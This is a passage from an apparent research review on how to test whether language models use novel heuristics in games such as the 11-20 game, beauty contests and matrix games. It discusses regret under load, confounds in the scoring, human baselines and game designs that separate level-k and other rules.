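Rising regret is the most direct sign that a model is under load. *GENSTRAT* could compute exact regret for 24 of its 50 games. From the easiest third of the games to the hardest, the share of zero-regret decisions fell from 98 to 93 per cent for the strongest group of models and from 89 to 69 per cent for the weakest. However, only two of the 16 hardest games were small enough to score. GPT-6 Astra stayed at or above 98.6 per cent in every third, so the scored games put little load on it and couldn't show what it does when its reasoning fails.

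Regret is a useful check only against a suitable opponent. Against an equilibrium player in the 11-20 game, a model could stop reasoning, always answer 15 and still have zero regret. Low winnings can also mislead. In one of the easier card games, Astra correctly derived an equilibrium that includes bluffing, then lost six chips per bluff to Llama 3.3, which called every time. Astra's reasoning about the game was sound, but it misjudged its opponent.

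Researchers also use the number of reasoning tokens as a measure of effort. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge, before any play, how fair and how fun 121 mostly new board games would be. They describe the reasoning models' token use as highly variable and unpredictable. A change in token use therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with the same model's usual variation. The direction of the change is also ambiguous. A model may write less because it has found a shortcut, it has given up or the problem is easy.

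Load should also have a graded effect. Testing several levels instead of two makes it less likely that another difference between the versions explains the result, or that a rise followed by a fall goes unnoticed. *GENSTRAT* divided the games into thirds by temporal contingency, and the gap between the best and worst model was 1.8, 3.0 and 5.0 chips. Emura and Sugawara used sums with numbers of 1 to 30 digits, and the three models that changed strategy made the most errors at 30 digits.

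### Failures that look like a new strategy

Load also causes ordinary failures, and some of them look just like a change of strategy. In the beauty contest with numbers from 1,250 to 8,761, an arithmetic slip of about 10 per cent moves the answer by one level. Giving the model a calculator, or checking the sums in its reasoning, helps to tell a slip from a change of strategy.

Discarding answers cut off by a token limit can make a heuristic that needs little reasoning look more common than it is. Suppose that, in 100 runs of the 11-20 game, 20 use the Endpoint rule after little reasoning and the other 80 reason at length. If a token limit cuts off half of the long runs and the experimenter discards them, the Endpoint rule accounts for 20 of the remaining 60. Its share rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although no run changed its strategy. Experimenters can avoid this by counting unfinished runs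 as a separate outcome and reporting shares of all 100 runs.

Software that handles invalid answers can produce an apparent heuristic by itself. In the eight-card game described above, the program reduces any bet above the legal maximum to the maximum, so a model that bets too much because it misread its chip count would seem to choose the upper endpoint. Elsewhere in *GENSTRAT*, models wrote complete strategies as programs. If the software failed twice to read a model's output, it substituted a default program that always takes the first option. This happened to 4 of the 40 programs by Gemma 4. In the tournament, the software replaced unreadable answers with random legal moves, but this affected at most 0.33 per cent of any model's moves. Experimenters should report such replacements for each level of load, since they may become more common as the task gets harder.

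### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

These problems were central to a dispute in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, and near that point the models began to write fewer reasoning tokens, although they had not reached their token limit. The researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

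Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed a Claude model as co-author, argued that the experiment had measured things other than reasoning. Writing out every move of a large puzzle could exceed the output limit, and the models did well when Lawsen asked for a short program that generates the moves instead. The river-crossing puzzle had no solution at the larger sizes, so the scoring counted correct refusals as failures. Lawsen later said the reply was a joke and contained errors, but the unsolvable puzzles were a real flaw.

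A small, constant error rate can also cause a sudden collapse, even if the model's strategy does not change. A model that gets each Tower of Hanoi move right 99.9 per cent of the time completes the 255 moves for 8 disks in 77 per cent of attempts, the 1,023 moves for 10 disks in 36 per cent, and the 4,095 moves for 12 disks in under 2 per cent.

Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles once these were limited to solvable ones. Models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks, even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time, so output limits don't fully explain the failures. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, had models vote on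 each one, and completed more than a million moves without an error. Models could evidently carry out the individual steps but had difficulty stringing many of them together. All of these results concern models from 2025 or earlier.

### What a load-induced rule predicts

If load causes a model to use the Endpoint rule, the share of its choices that follow the rule must rise with load. If the model just has a habit of choosing endpoints, the share should stay about the same. People have habits of this kind. In *Cognitive Load and Mixed Strategies*, Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues (2024) found that subjects in a repeated hide-and-seek game didn't mix their choices in the predicted proportions, and that each choice depended partly on earlier ones. They found no strong evidence that either pattern was related to the subjects' available cognitive resources.

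A rising share of endpoint choices isn't sufficient, because a model that chooses more randomly under load will also pick the endpoints more often if it rarely picked them before. In the 11-20 game, a player choosing uniformly at random picks 11 or 20 in 20 per cent of runs. Random choice alone could therefore explain an increase from 5 to 15 per cent, but not one from 20 to 60 per cent.

Extending the range downwards makes the test stricter. The equilibrium is the same for ranges of 11-20, 6-20 and 1-20, but a random player would choose an endpoint 20, 13 and 10 per cent of the time respectively. If regret against a fixed opponent rises as the range widens, and the model chooses the lowest number (11, 6 or 1) more often, neither random choice nor a change in the equilibrium can explain the pattern. If regret stays flat, the wider range probably hasn't put the model under load, and the experimenter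 needs a harder version.

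## What counts as absent from human play and from game theory

If a model chooses endpoints more often as a game gets harder, the Endpoint rule would be a heuristic, but it would be novel only if people don't already use it and game theory doesn't predict it. To check this, a researcher needs a reference set, which is a list of known human and game-theoretic rules to compare with the model's choices.

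Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli don't provide such a list. They name two human biases, anchoring (the pull of a number one has just seen) and framing (reacting to how someone describes a choice), but neither is a rule for playing games. They also describe the minima, maxima and means that models chose as "natural focal points", although focal points are a well-known idea about how people choose.

### Solution concepts

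The first group in the reference set consists of rules that game theorists have derived. The matrix game from the 2025 study can illustrate these rules. The table shows the row player's earnings, with the average of each row at the end. The column player earns the same amount as the row player in every cell.

| | K | L | M | N | O | P | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 75 | 27 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 18 | 43.8 |
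| Row B | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 | 47.8 |
| Row C | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 | 63.7 |
| Row D | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 | 55.7 |
| Row E | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 | 49.7 |
| Row F | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 94 | 62.5 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in fixed actions, where neither player gains by switching alone. In one, the players choose A and M and each earns 96. In the other, they choose F and P and each earns 94. Payoff dominance means choosing the equilibrium that is better for everyone, so a row player who follows it chooses A. A maximin row player chooses C, because its worst outcome is 41, compared with 8 for A.

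An action is dominant if it does better than every other action whatever the opponent does, like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. No row in this matrix is dominant, because each one is the best response to a different column. An action is weakly dominant if it never does worse than any other action and sometimes does better than each of them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) uses the two-player beauty contest as an example. In this game, the guess closest to a fraction of the average wins. That target always lies closer to the lower guess, so a guess of 0 wins or ties against any other. If the fraction is two thirds and the players guess 0 and 40, the average is 20, the target is 13.3, and 0 wins.

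### Human rules in one-shot games

The second group contains rules that experimenters have found in people who play a game once. The main one is level-k reasoning. In the matrix, a level-1 row player, who expects the opponent to choose at random, picks C, which yields 63.7 on average. A level-2 row player expects the column player to be level-1 and choose K, and therefore picks B.

Some people don't think about the opponent. They may look for the highest possible payoff, which leads to A, or the best average payoff, which leads to C. Others pick a focal point, an action chosen because it stands out, such as the first one on the list.

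| Rule | Matrix game, row player | 11-20 game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | A or F in fixed actions | random mix of 15 to 20 |
| Payoff dominance | A | no prediction |
| Maximin | C | 20 |
| Highest possible own payoff | A | 19 |
| Best average payoff | C | 19 |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | C, B, D | 19, 18, 17 |
| Levels 4, 5 and 6 | E, F, A | 16, 15, 14 |

Levels 1 to 6 cover every row of the matrix, so if the reference set includes every level, no single choice in this game can fall outside it. The 11-20 game has the same problem. Arad and Rubinstein note that every number in it is a level-k choice for some k, but they don't think that people who ask for 11 have reasoned through nine steps. The reference set should therefore include only levels that people have been shown to use, and a researcher should judge a rule by its predictions over several games.

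The endpoints of the matrix are a particularly poor test because A and F, the first and last rows, are also the two equilibrium actions. A model that always chose one of them could be following the Endpoint rule or playing an equilibrium.

Even the levels that researchers report for people can come from the fitting method. Arad and Rubinstein discuss a hide-and-seek game in which Crawford and Iriberri's best-fitting model implied many level-3 and level-4 players. Penczynski examined the arguments that players gave in this game and found that few went beyond two steps and that players didn't share a starting point. So a good statistical fit alone is a weak reason to add a rule to the list.

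### Human rules in repeated games

The third group covers rules people use when they play the same game for many rounds. With win-stay lose-shift, a player repeats a move after winning and changes it after losing, so someone who loses with rock in rock-paper-scissors switches to paper or scissors. With tit for tat, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, so if the other player defects in round 3, the player defects in round 4. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* cites earlier experiments in which people used both rules.

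These rules depend on the result of a previous round, so they can't explain an answer of 11 or 15 in a game that the model plays once. The Endpoint rule therefore has to be compared with the first two groups.

### How people play the 11-20 game

In Arad and Rubinstein's main experiment, 108 economics students in Tel Aviv played the 11-20 game once for real money. None of them had studied game theory.

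| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (per cent) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium (per cent) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

After choosing, the students unexpectedly had to explain their choice. Most of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described undercutting step by step. Those who asked for 11 to 16 often called their choice a guess, and nobody who asked for 11 to 15 explained it as five to nine steps of reasoning. Only six explanations mentioned that undercutting eventually leads back to 20.

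The statistical model that best fitted these choices had players at levels 0 to 3 and an error rate of 32 per cent, with errors spread evenly over the ten numbers. It therefore predicts that about 3.2 per cent of students ask for 11 by mistake. The actual figure was 4 per cent, so students asked for 11 about as often as we would expect from random errors alone. Only one student asked for 15.

Another 72 students played a version in which asking for 20 also earned the bonus if the other player asked for 11. This change made the last step of the cycle explicit and 20 a more attractive starting point, but Arad and Rubinstein found that it didn't make people reason more deeply.

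Of the four numbers that models favoured in the 2025 study, 19 and 20 are clearly not new, because people choose them at levels 1 and 0 respectively. A typical reason students gave for choosing 20 was that it is the highest certain amount. Only 11, as the lowest allowed number, and 15, as the lowest number in the equilibrium range, are candidates for a novel heuristic.

### Whether focal points already cover 11 and 15

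Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how people coordinate without talking. When two people can win a prize by naming the same side of a coin, most say heads, although tails would work just as well. When Schelling asked people to try to name the same positive number, the most common answer was 1, the lowest they could have chosen. So people sometimes choose an endpoint because it stands out.

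However, Schelling's players had good reason to choose an obvious number, because they wanted to match each other. In the 11-20 game, players earn nothing extra by matching, and an obvious number is easy to undercut. Focal-point theory therefore explains why people start reasoning from 20, but not why a player should ask for 11. A model that asks for 11 because that number stands out would be using a known human rule in a game where the rule doesn't help and people rarely seem to use it.

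The case of 15 is different, because o3-mini justified it as the lowest of six equally good numbers. Game theory doesn't prescribe how an individual player should break such a tie, as long as the population plays the equilibrium mix. We can't tell from the Tel Aviv data whether people use this tie-break, because a player has to work out the equilibrium range before choosing its lowest number, and students who have never studied game theory are unlikely to do that. The right comparison would be with people who can solve the game, but neither study includes them.

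The number 15 also stands out because it is round and is one of the two middle options from 11 to 20. The 2025 study lists means as well as minima and maxima among the models' focal points, so an answer of 15 could come from either kind of rule.

On this evidence, the Endpoint rule doesn't count as a novel heuristic. People are already known to choose a number because it stands out, and no one has tested the tie-break that leads to 15 on suitable people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek V3 do seem unusual in how often they chose 11 or a number near it, since only 4 per cent of the students asked for 11.

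### New rules or known rules at different rates

Other comparisons between models and people mostly find this kind of difference too. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* compares six models from 2024 and early 2025 with people from earlier laboratory experiments. In its version of rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Both people and models instead chose the three moves about equally often.

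The models' most distinctive habit was to downgrade after a loss. Many did this more than 60 per cent of the time, while people reacted to losses in more varied ways. If rock has just lost to paper, downgrading means playing scissors, which beats paper. A simple explanation is that the model is choosing the best response to an opponent who repeats their last move.

This rule also explains how the models did against two simple programs. One program usually repeated a winning move, and the models beat it by an average of 4.5 wins over 50 rounds, compared with 2.0 for people. The other usually downgraded after a win. If it had just won with paper, it switched to rock, which beat the model's scissors. The models lost to this program by 6.4 wins, while people adapted and beat it by the same margin. So the main difference is that the models kept using a sensible rule after it had stopped working.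 But each model played each program only three times, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

The same study found a stranger difference in the prisoner's dilemma. Some prompts described a game of one round, and others described a game that would continue after each round with a probability of zero, which is the same thing. People cooperated in 10 per cent of choices with the first wording and 9 per cent with the second, while models cooperated in 16 and 33 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent. No rule in the reference set predicts this increase, but the models may be reacting to the wording, since the second prompt mentions possible further rounds.

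Teo compared the whole spread of choices by Qwen 2.5 models with human data, using 360 combinations of settings such as model size and temperature. Changing the settings made the models' choices somewhat more varied, as human choices are, but didn't reproduce the mix of reasoning behind human choices. In the common-pot game, the models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't contribute less in a round they knew was the last. If Teo is right that the models retrieve a fixed level, they are using level-k reasoning without the adjustments that people make. The last-round result may not hold for other models, because the 25 models in Affonso's benchmark, which Teo discusses, did switch to defection in the last round.

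In the beauty contest, too, models mostly used known rules. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025, Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization) repeated five human studies with five models. Each model gave 50 answers in each of 16 versions of the game. GPT-4o classified all but 23 of the 4,000 explanations as level-k or equilibrium reasoning.

The models usually guessed lower than people did, but how much lower depended on which people the researchers used for comparison. The table shows average guesses in a contest with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average guess. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents.

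| Player | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audience |
|---|---|---|
| People in this group | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.9 | 0.7 |

All five models guessed lower than the first-year students, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed slightly higher than the conference audience. A guess that looks unusually sophisticated compared with the students' guesses can therefore be ordinary for an expert.

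The models also missed a rule that some people find. In two-player contests, none of their 500 explanations included the fact that 0 is weakly dominant. In the original human study, 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the conference audience chose 0, although a person may choose it without seeing why it is dominant. Failing to use a known rule is a real difference from some human play, but it doesn't show that the models used a new rule.

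People also did better than models in Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide a fixed budget over several battlefields. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of a version in which each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever sends more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Each tournament had about 205 valid human entries. The first had no model entries, the second had a few, and the third had as many from models as from people. People took every place in the top ten in both tournaments that included models.

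The entry that won the first tournament sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. It beats an even split of 11 or 12 trips per state by five states to four, because it sends few trips to four states and concentrates the rest on the other five. Dagaev and colleagues describe the models' entries as simpler and more stereotyped than the human ones, and attribute the human advantage to better-calibrated heuristics. They don't report a new kind of rule in the models' play. The human players were volunteers, and more than half had a background in mathematics, computing or natural science, so they probably played better than average.

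The human players in these tournaments could submit a new strategy each time, but they hardly changed their strategies when models joined. Using the same rule against different opponents is therefore not unique to models, even though people adapted much better to the simple programs in rock-paper-scissors.

### What a fair human baseline needs

A comparison is only fair if the people and the model play the same game under the same conditions. Giving them the same instructions is the simplest way to ensure this, but it isn't always possible. Alekseenko and colleagues point out that people at a game theory conference know who they are, while a model has to be told. Their prompts also left out the prizes, which the original experiments had specified. Giving new human subjects the model's prompt avoids both problems, if the prompt makes sense to a person.

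The people and models being compared also have to face the same kind of opponent. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-player beauty contest with a target of two thirds of the average, once against other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Some of the students who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well, and some expected them to cooperate. Both models actually guessed 50. If a model's prompt mentions AI opponents, comparing its choices with those of people who played other people would mix up the effect of who is playing with the effect of who they are playing against.

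A claim about how models behave under load requires a comparison with people who are also under load. If Emura and Sugawara had compared their models only with people who were not doing sums, the models' fallback might have looked new. For the 11-20 game, Allred, Duffy and Smith's data from people under memory load are a better baseline for a model under load than the Tel Aviv data.

The average guess can also hide a rule that only a few people use. For example, Barak and Costa-Gomes classified 12 of their 72 students as having high strategic ability. These students chose 0 in at least one two-player contest, responded correctly to opponents whose choices they knew, and made choices consistent with their own predictions. For the tie-break that leads to 15, the baseline should include people who can solve for a mixed equilibrium and report their individual choices.

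Finally, the baseline has to cover many games, because a single game can't separate most of the rules. Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected human choices in thousands of generated matrix games. A researcher could give the same games to a model and directly compare its patterns of choice with the human ones, including patterns that nobody has named yet. An experiment on the Endpoint rule would still need its own human data, since these games don't have a numerical range like the 11-20 game does.

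### When a rule is missing from the list

Even with a good baseline, a rule missing from the reference set may still be one that people use. Perhaps nobody has looked for it, the people who use it were not in the sample, or researchers counted their choices as errors. The last possibility is a particular concern in the 11-20 game. Arad and Rubinstein's fitted model treats every request from 11 to 16 as random, so it would count a student who deliberately chose 11 as having made an error.

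It is better to estimate how often people use a rule than to claim that they never use it. If none of n people make a certain choice, the true share is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. None of the 108 students asked for 12, so the upper limit for similar students is about 2.8 per cent. One student asked for 15, so the limit for that choice is a little over 4 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 people, none of whom made the choice.

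These limits apply to choices, and several rules can lead to the same choice. To estimate how many people follow the Endpoint rule, a researcher can have them play several games with different ranges and count those who keep choosing endpoints. A researcher can also fit flexible models or programs to the human choices and test whether adding the Endpoint rule improves their predictions for new games. If the rule helps predict a language model's choices but not those of people under the same conditions, that is much stronger evidence that it is absent from human play than its absence from a list.

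Someone could still find a group of people who follow the rule, perhaps among professional game theorists or in another country. That would refute the claim that the rule is novel, but the measured difference between the model and the people in the sample would remain. This difference is usually what matters to a researcher who uses a model in place of human subjects. A model that asks for 11 in most sessions is a poor substitute for the Tel Aviv students, even though four of them also asked for 11.

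## Games in which rival rules predict different choices

Comparing a model's choices with a list of known rules only helps if the rules predict different choices. Statisticians call this property identifiability. If two rules predict each answer with the same probability, as level 0 and maximin do in the 11-20 game when both allow for the same errors, more runs won't help show which rule the model is using. To tell them apart, the researcher has to change the game or collect data other than choices.

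### Working through the six-by-six matrix

The matrix game in the 2025 study has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli report that the models' final choices against an expert leaned towards "the highest value response", presumably row A, which contains the largest payoff in the table. But A also belongs to the better of the two equilibria in this common-interest game (A and M give each player 96, F and P give 94).

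To find out which levels lead to A, we need to work through both players' reasoning. Level 0 picks at random, so a level-1 row player compares the row averages and picks C. A level-1 column player compares the column averages and picks K, which averages 66.7. At each higher level, a player responds to the other's choice one level down. For example, a level-2 column player expects C and picks N, which pays 81, so a level-3 row player expects N.

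| Level | Row player expects | Best row | Second-best row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a random column | C (63.7) | F (62.5) |
| 2 | K | B (77) | A (75) |
| 3 | N | D (82) | C (81) |
| 4 | O | E (85) | B (84) |
| 5 | P | F (94) | D (92) |
| 6 | M | A (96) | E (91) |
| 7 | P | F (94) | D (92) |
| 8 | M | A (96) | E (91) |

After level 5, the choices alternate between A and F. A choice of A therefore fits every even level from 6 up, as well as payoff dominance, "pick the largest number" and "pick the first row". It could also be a mistake by a level 2 player, for whom A earns only two points less than B. The margins are just as small at levels 3 to 5, where the second-best row is always the best choice for a player two levels lower. If mistakes that lose fewer points are more common, as quantal response assumes, even the lower levels are hard to tell apart in this game.

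One test would keep the same payoffs but make the model the column player, since the study's prompt always made it the row player. In the column role, levels 6 and 8 predict P, while payoff dominance and "pick the largest number" both predict M.

Separating those last two rules requires a different matrix. The version below changes only one cell in row B and one in row F. The two players still earn the same payoff in every cell except row B, column L, where the column player's payoff stays at 56.

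| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 77 | 99 (was 56) | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
| F | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 98 (was 94) |

The row player's choices at levels 1 to 8 are still C, B, D, E, F, A, F, A, and the two equilibria are in the same places. But payoff dominance now picks F, because 98 is more than 96, and the row player's largest payoff is now in row B. F and B are also the choices at some levels, so the researcher has to look at the answers from both matrices together.

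| Rule | Original matrix | Changed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | B | B |
| Level 5 or 7 | F | F |
| Level 6 or 8 | A | A |
| Payoff dominance | A | F |
| Largest number | A | B |
| First row | A | A |

Moving row A to the middle of the list would separate the first-row rule from levels 6 and 8. If each rule has a 10 per cent error rate, spread evenly over the other five rows, a single choice of A in the changed matrix is 45 times as likely under level 6 as under payoff dominance (0.90 against 0.02). In the original matrix, A is equally likely under both.

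### Rules that choices alone cannot separate

Some rules predict the same choice in every game. If level 0 picks at random, level 1 always chooses the option with the best average payoff. The two rules differ in what the player believes about the opponent, so the experimenter has to vary or measure beliefs to distinguish them. In the six-by-six game, the prompt could state that the opponent always picks O. A player who goes by averages still picks C, while one who responds to the opponent picks E, which gives a payoff of 85.

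Experimenters can also ask players what they expect others to do, which can distinguish players who make the same choice for different reasons. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied 394 students playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each student chose one of ten strategies for the whole game and, in the first and last games, reported what they thought others would choose. Two students might both choose to defect in every round, one because she expects others to pick strategies at random (level 1) and the other because she expects them always to defect (level 2).

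Researchers should specify how level-0 players behave before looking at the data, because otherwise they can explain almost any choice as level-k reasoning. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) proves that any rationalizable action (roughly, one that a rational player could choose while believing that the others are rational too) is a level-1 choice for some belief about level 0. In the six-by-six matrix, every row is the best response to some column, so any row could be classified as level 1.

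A player correctly identified as level 2 may have stopped there because she can't reason further or because she expects a level-1 opponent. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* separates these causes by adding games in which the same level takes one more step of reasoning. More than half of the people at levels 2 and 3 failed to take the extra step, so they had reached the limit of their reasoning ability.

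### Giving each depth its own action

Zhang and Sarkar turn part of this problem into a formal condition. Write a^(0) for the level-0 action and a^(k) for the best response to a^(k−1). A game is level-K distinguishable if

$$a^{(k_1)} \neq a^{(k_2)} \quad \text{for all } 0 \le k_1 < k_2 \le K$$

No two levels up to K share an action. K has a limit when players choose whole numbers from a fixed range, because the sequence of actions must eventually repeat.

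Some games can't distinguish a player who reasons two steps ahead from one who doesn't reason at all. In one negotiation game that researchers have used with language models, two players divide a pool of items. Zhang and Sarkar simplify it to a single round, in which each player claims some items and both get nothing if the claims overlap. Suppose the pool has three books and two hats, and level 0 claims two books and one hat. The best response is to claim everything else, so level 1 claims one book and one hat. Level 2 then claims the remaining two books and one hat, which is the same claim that level 0 makes.

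To test deeper reasoning, they built a game called Ring 11-20. It draws on *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015), in which people played games arranged in a ring, where each player's earnings depend on a neighbour's choice. Changing a distant player's payoffs affects only people who reason far enough around the ring. In Kneeland's data, 93 per cent of subjects were rational, and 71 per cent were rational and also believed that others were.

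In Ring 11-20, five players each choose a number from 1 to 20 and receive that amount. A player gets 10 more for choosing exactly 3 less than the left neighbour, and 3 more for choosing exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. A level-0 player chooses 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and so chooses 17, which gives 17 + 10 = 27, while choosing 20 gives 20. By the same reasoning, a level-2 player chooses 14 and a level-3 player chooses 11.

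At level 4, the choice goes up instead of down. The player expects 11 from both neighbours, so going down by 3 again, to 8, would earn 18. Choosing 20 would earn 20, and choosing 18 would earn 21 because it gets the other bonus, so 18 is the best choice. The full sequence of choices from level 0 to level 9 is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13.

The jumps are useful because a model can appear to reason deeply when the sequence is simpler. In Zhang and Sarkar's version of the 11-20 game, players at each level request two less than those at the level below, so a model could double the level and subtract, without working out any best responses beyond the first. In the ring, the same shortcut gives 8, 5 and 2 after 11, none of which is the choice at any level.

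However, the condition separates levels from one another but not from other kinds of rule. The original 11-20 game meets it up to level 9, yet a request for 20 still fits three rules. In Ring 11-20, the level-10 choice is 20 again, so Zhang and Sarkar excluded the trials where level 10 was the target. The models chose 20 in 230 of those 320 trials, where 20 was the correct answer, the level-0 choice and the upper endpoint.

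### Errors in depth

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Besides the ring and the modified 11-20 game, they used two other games:

- In the all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12, and a tie gives each 6. Level 0 bids 0, and each further level bids one more.
- In the Nash demand game, two players each demand from 1 to 20. They get what they demand if the total is at most 20. Otherwise the lower demand earns 80 per cent of its value and the other earns nothing. Level 0 demands 20, and each further level up to 9 demands one less.

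The table shows how often the models chose exactly the scored answer, first when the prompt described the opponent's level and then when the models had to infer it from 30 past choices that contained relatively few errors.

| Model | 11-20, told / inferred | All-pay auction, told / inferred | Nash demand, told / inferred | Ring 11-20, told / inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
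| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10 | 83.5 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90 | 87.5 / 14 | 88 / 2.5 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91 / 18 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 87 / 55 |

When told the level, three of the models were usually right even in the ring, so they weren't just repeating a constant step. Sonnet tended to stop one step early once the target passed level 4. Zhang and Sarkar examined the steps in its written reasoning and found that most of the best responses were correct, but the chain was the wrong length.

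The prompt may have contributed to this. It described opponents at levels 0 to 3 in words but named the level for those at 4 and above, which is where Sonnet's errors began. Perhaps Sonnet played at the named level instead of one above it. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the change in wording from the effect of greater depth.

They also checked whether the models' reasoning traces agreed with their actions. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each trace without seeing the final choice and copied out what the player expected the opponent to do. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the depth implied by this belief almost always matched the depth implied by the choice. The true agreement is probably a little lower, because the comparison excludes trials in which either depth was unclear, and those trials are more likely to contain confused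 reasoning.

### When a wrong answer pays more

The scores for inferred levels look very poor in two of the games, largely because the scoring assumes that the opponent always plays the exact choice for their level. The simulated opponents sometimes chose other numbers, and the models could see this in the record. Responding to the opponent's usual choice and maximising expected payoff are therefore different rules in these games, and they often predict different choices.

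By the paper's formula, a level-3 opponent in the auction bids 3 about 63 per cent of the time and 4 about 23 per cent. The scored answer is 4, which earns 5.0 on average, but a bid of 5 earns 5.9. Against every opponent from level 1 to level 8, the most profitable bid is one above the scored answer. A perfect payoff maximiser would match the scored answer against only one of the ten opponents and come within one level of it against nine. The models' results were similar, with exact matches in 10 to 18 per cent of trials and answers within one level in 77.5 to 89.5 per cent.

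In the Nash demand game the gap is larger. Against a level-3 opponent, the demand scored as correct, 16, earns about 5.7, while a demand of 13 earns more than 9. The models' accuracy of under 3 per cent is therefore poor evidence that they failed to understand the opponent.

Payoff maximising fits the ring less well. A player following that rule would match the scored answer against four of the nine opponents that count (44 per cent), while the models matched the scored answer in 55 to 66 per cent of trials. The models seem to have responded to the opponents' usual choice at least some of the time, even where 20 would have given a slightly higher payoff.

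Zhang and Sarkar also found that models scored higher when their traces mentioned that the opponent was reasoning about them. Sonnet's accuracy was 40 per cent in these trials and 19 per cent in the rest. Since the score rewards level-k choices, this suggests that such traces are associated with level-k reasoning, but not necessarily with higher earnings.

### The fallback to 70

The same ambiguity affects the 64 of 80 trials in which models asked for 70 instead of 50 against a level-9 opponent, because 70 paid slightly more. The traces show that the models had identified the opponent almost exactly.

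Falling back to the level-0 choice could be stated as the candidate heuristic "when further reasoning is difficult, take the largest certain amount". This conflicts with a rule of choosing the lowest number, since 50 was the lowest number and the models mostly avoided it. None of the study's four games can separate the fallback heuristic from the Endpoint rule, because the level-0 choice is an endpoint in all of them (70, 0, 20 and 20).

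A small change to the game would separate the fallback, the Endpoint rule and payoff maximising. Players could ask for any amount from 45 to 80, but requests above 70 would pay nothing. The record could show that the opponent asked for 52 in all 30 rounds. The most profitable request would be 50, which pays 74, while a model falling back on the certain amount would ask for 70 and one following the Endpoint rule would ask for 45 or 80. If models still asked for 70, they would be using a heuristic, but not a new one, since the Tel Aviv students gave the same reason for asking for 20.

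### Choosing the games

Generating games at random is not enough to separate rival rules. Fudenberg and Liang (2019), in *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, found that level 1 predicted people's most common choice in 72 per cent of 86 laboratory games. A version that allowed for risk aversion predicted 89 per cent in games with random payoffs, leaving few games that could reveal another rule. They therefore trained an algorithm to predict how often people would follow the risk-averse version, and kept generating games until they had 200 in which the predicted share was at most half. In these games, whether an action belonged to the equilibrium that was best for both players predicted people's choices well.

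A researcher can also calculate how well a game separates two rules before running it. If the rules give each choice x the probabilities P(x) and Q(x), the average information from one run, when the first rule is true, is

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

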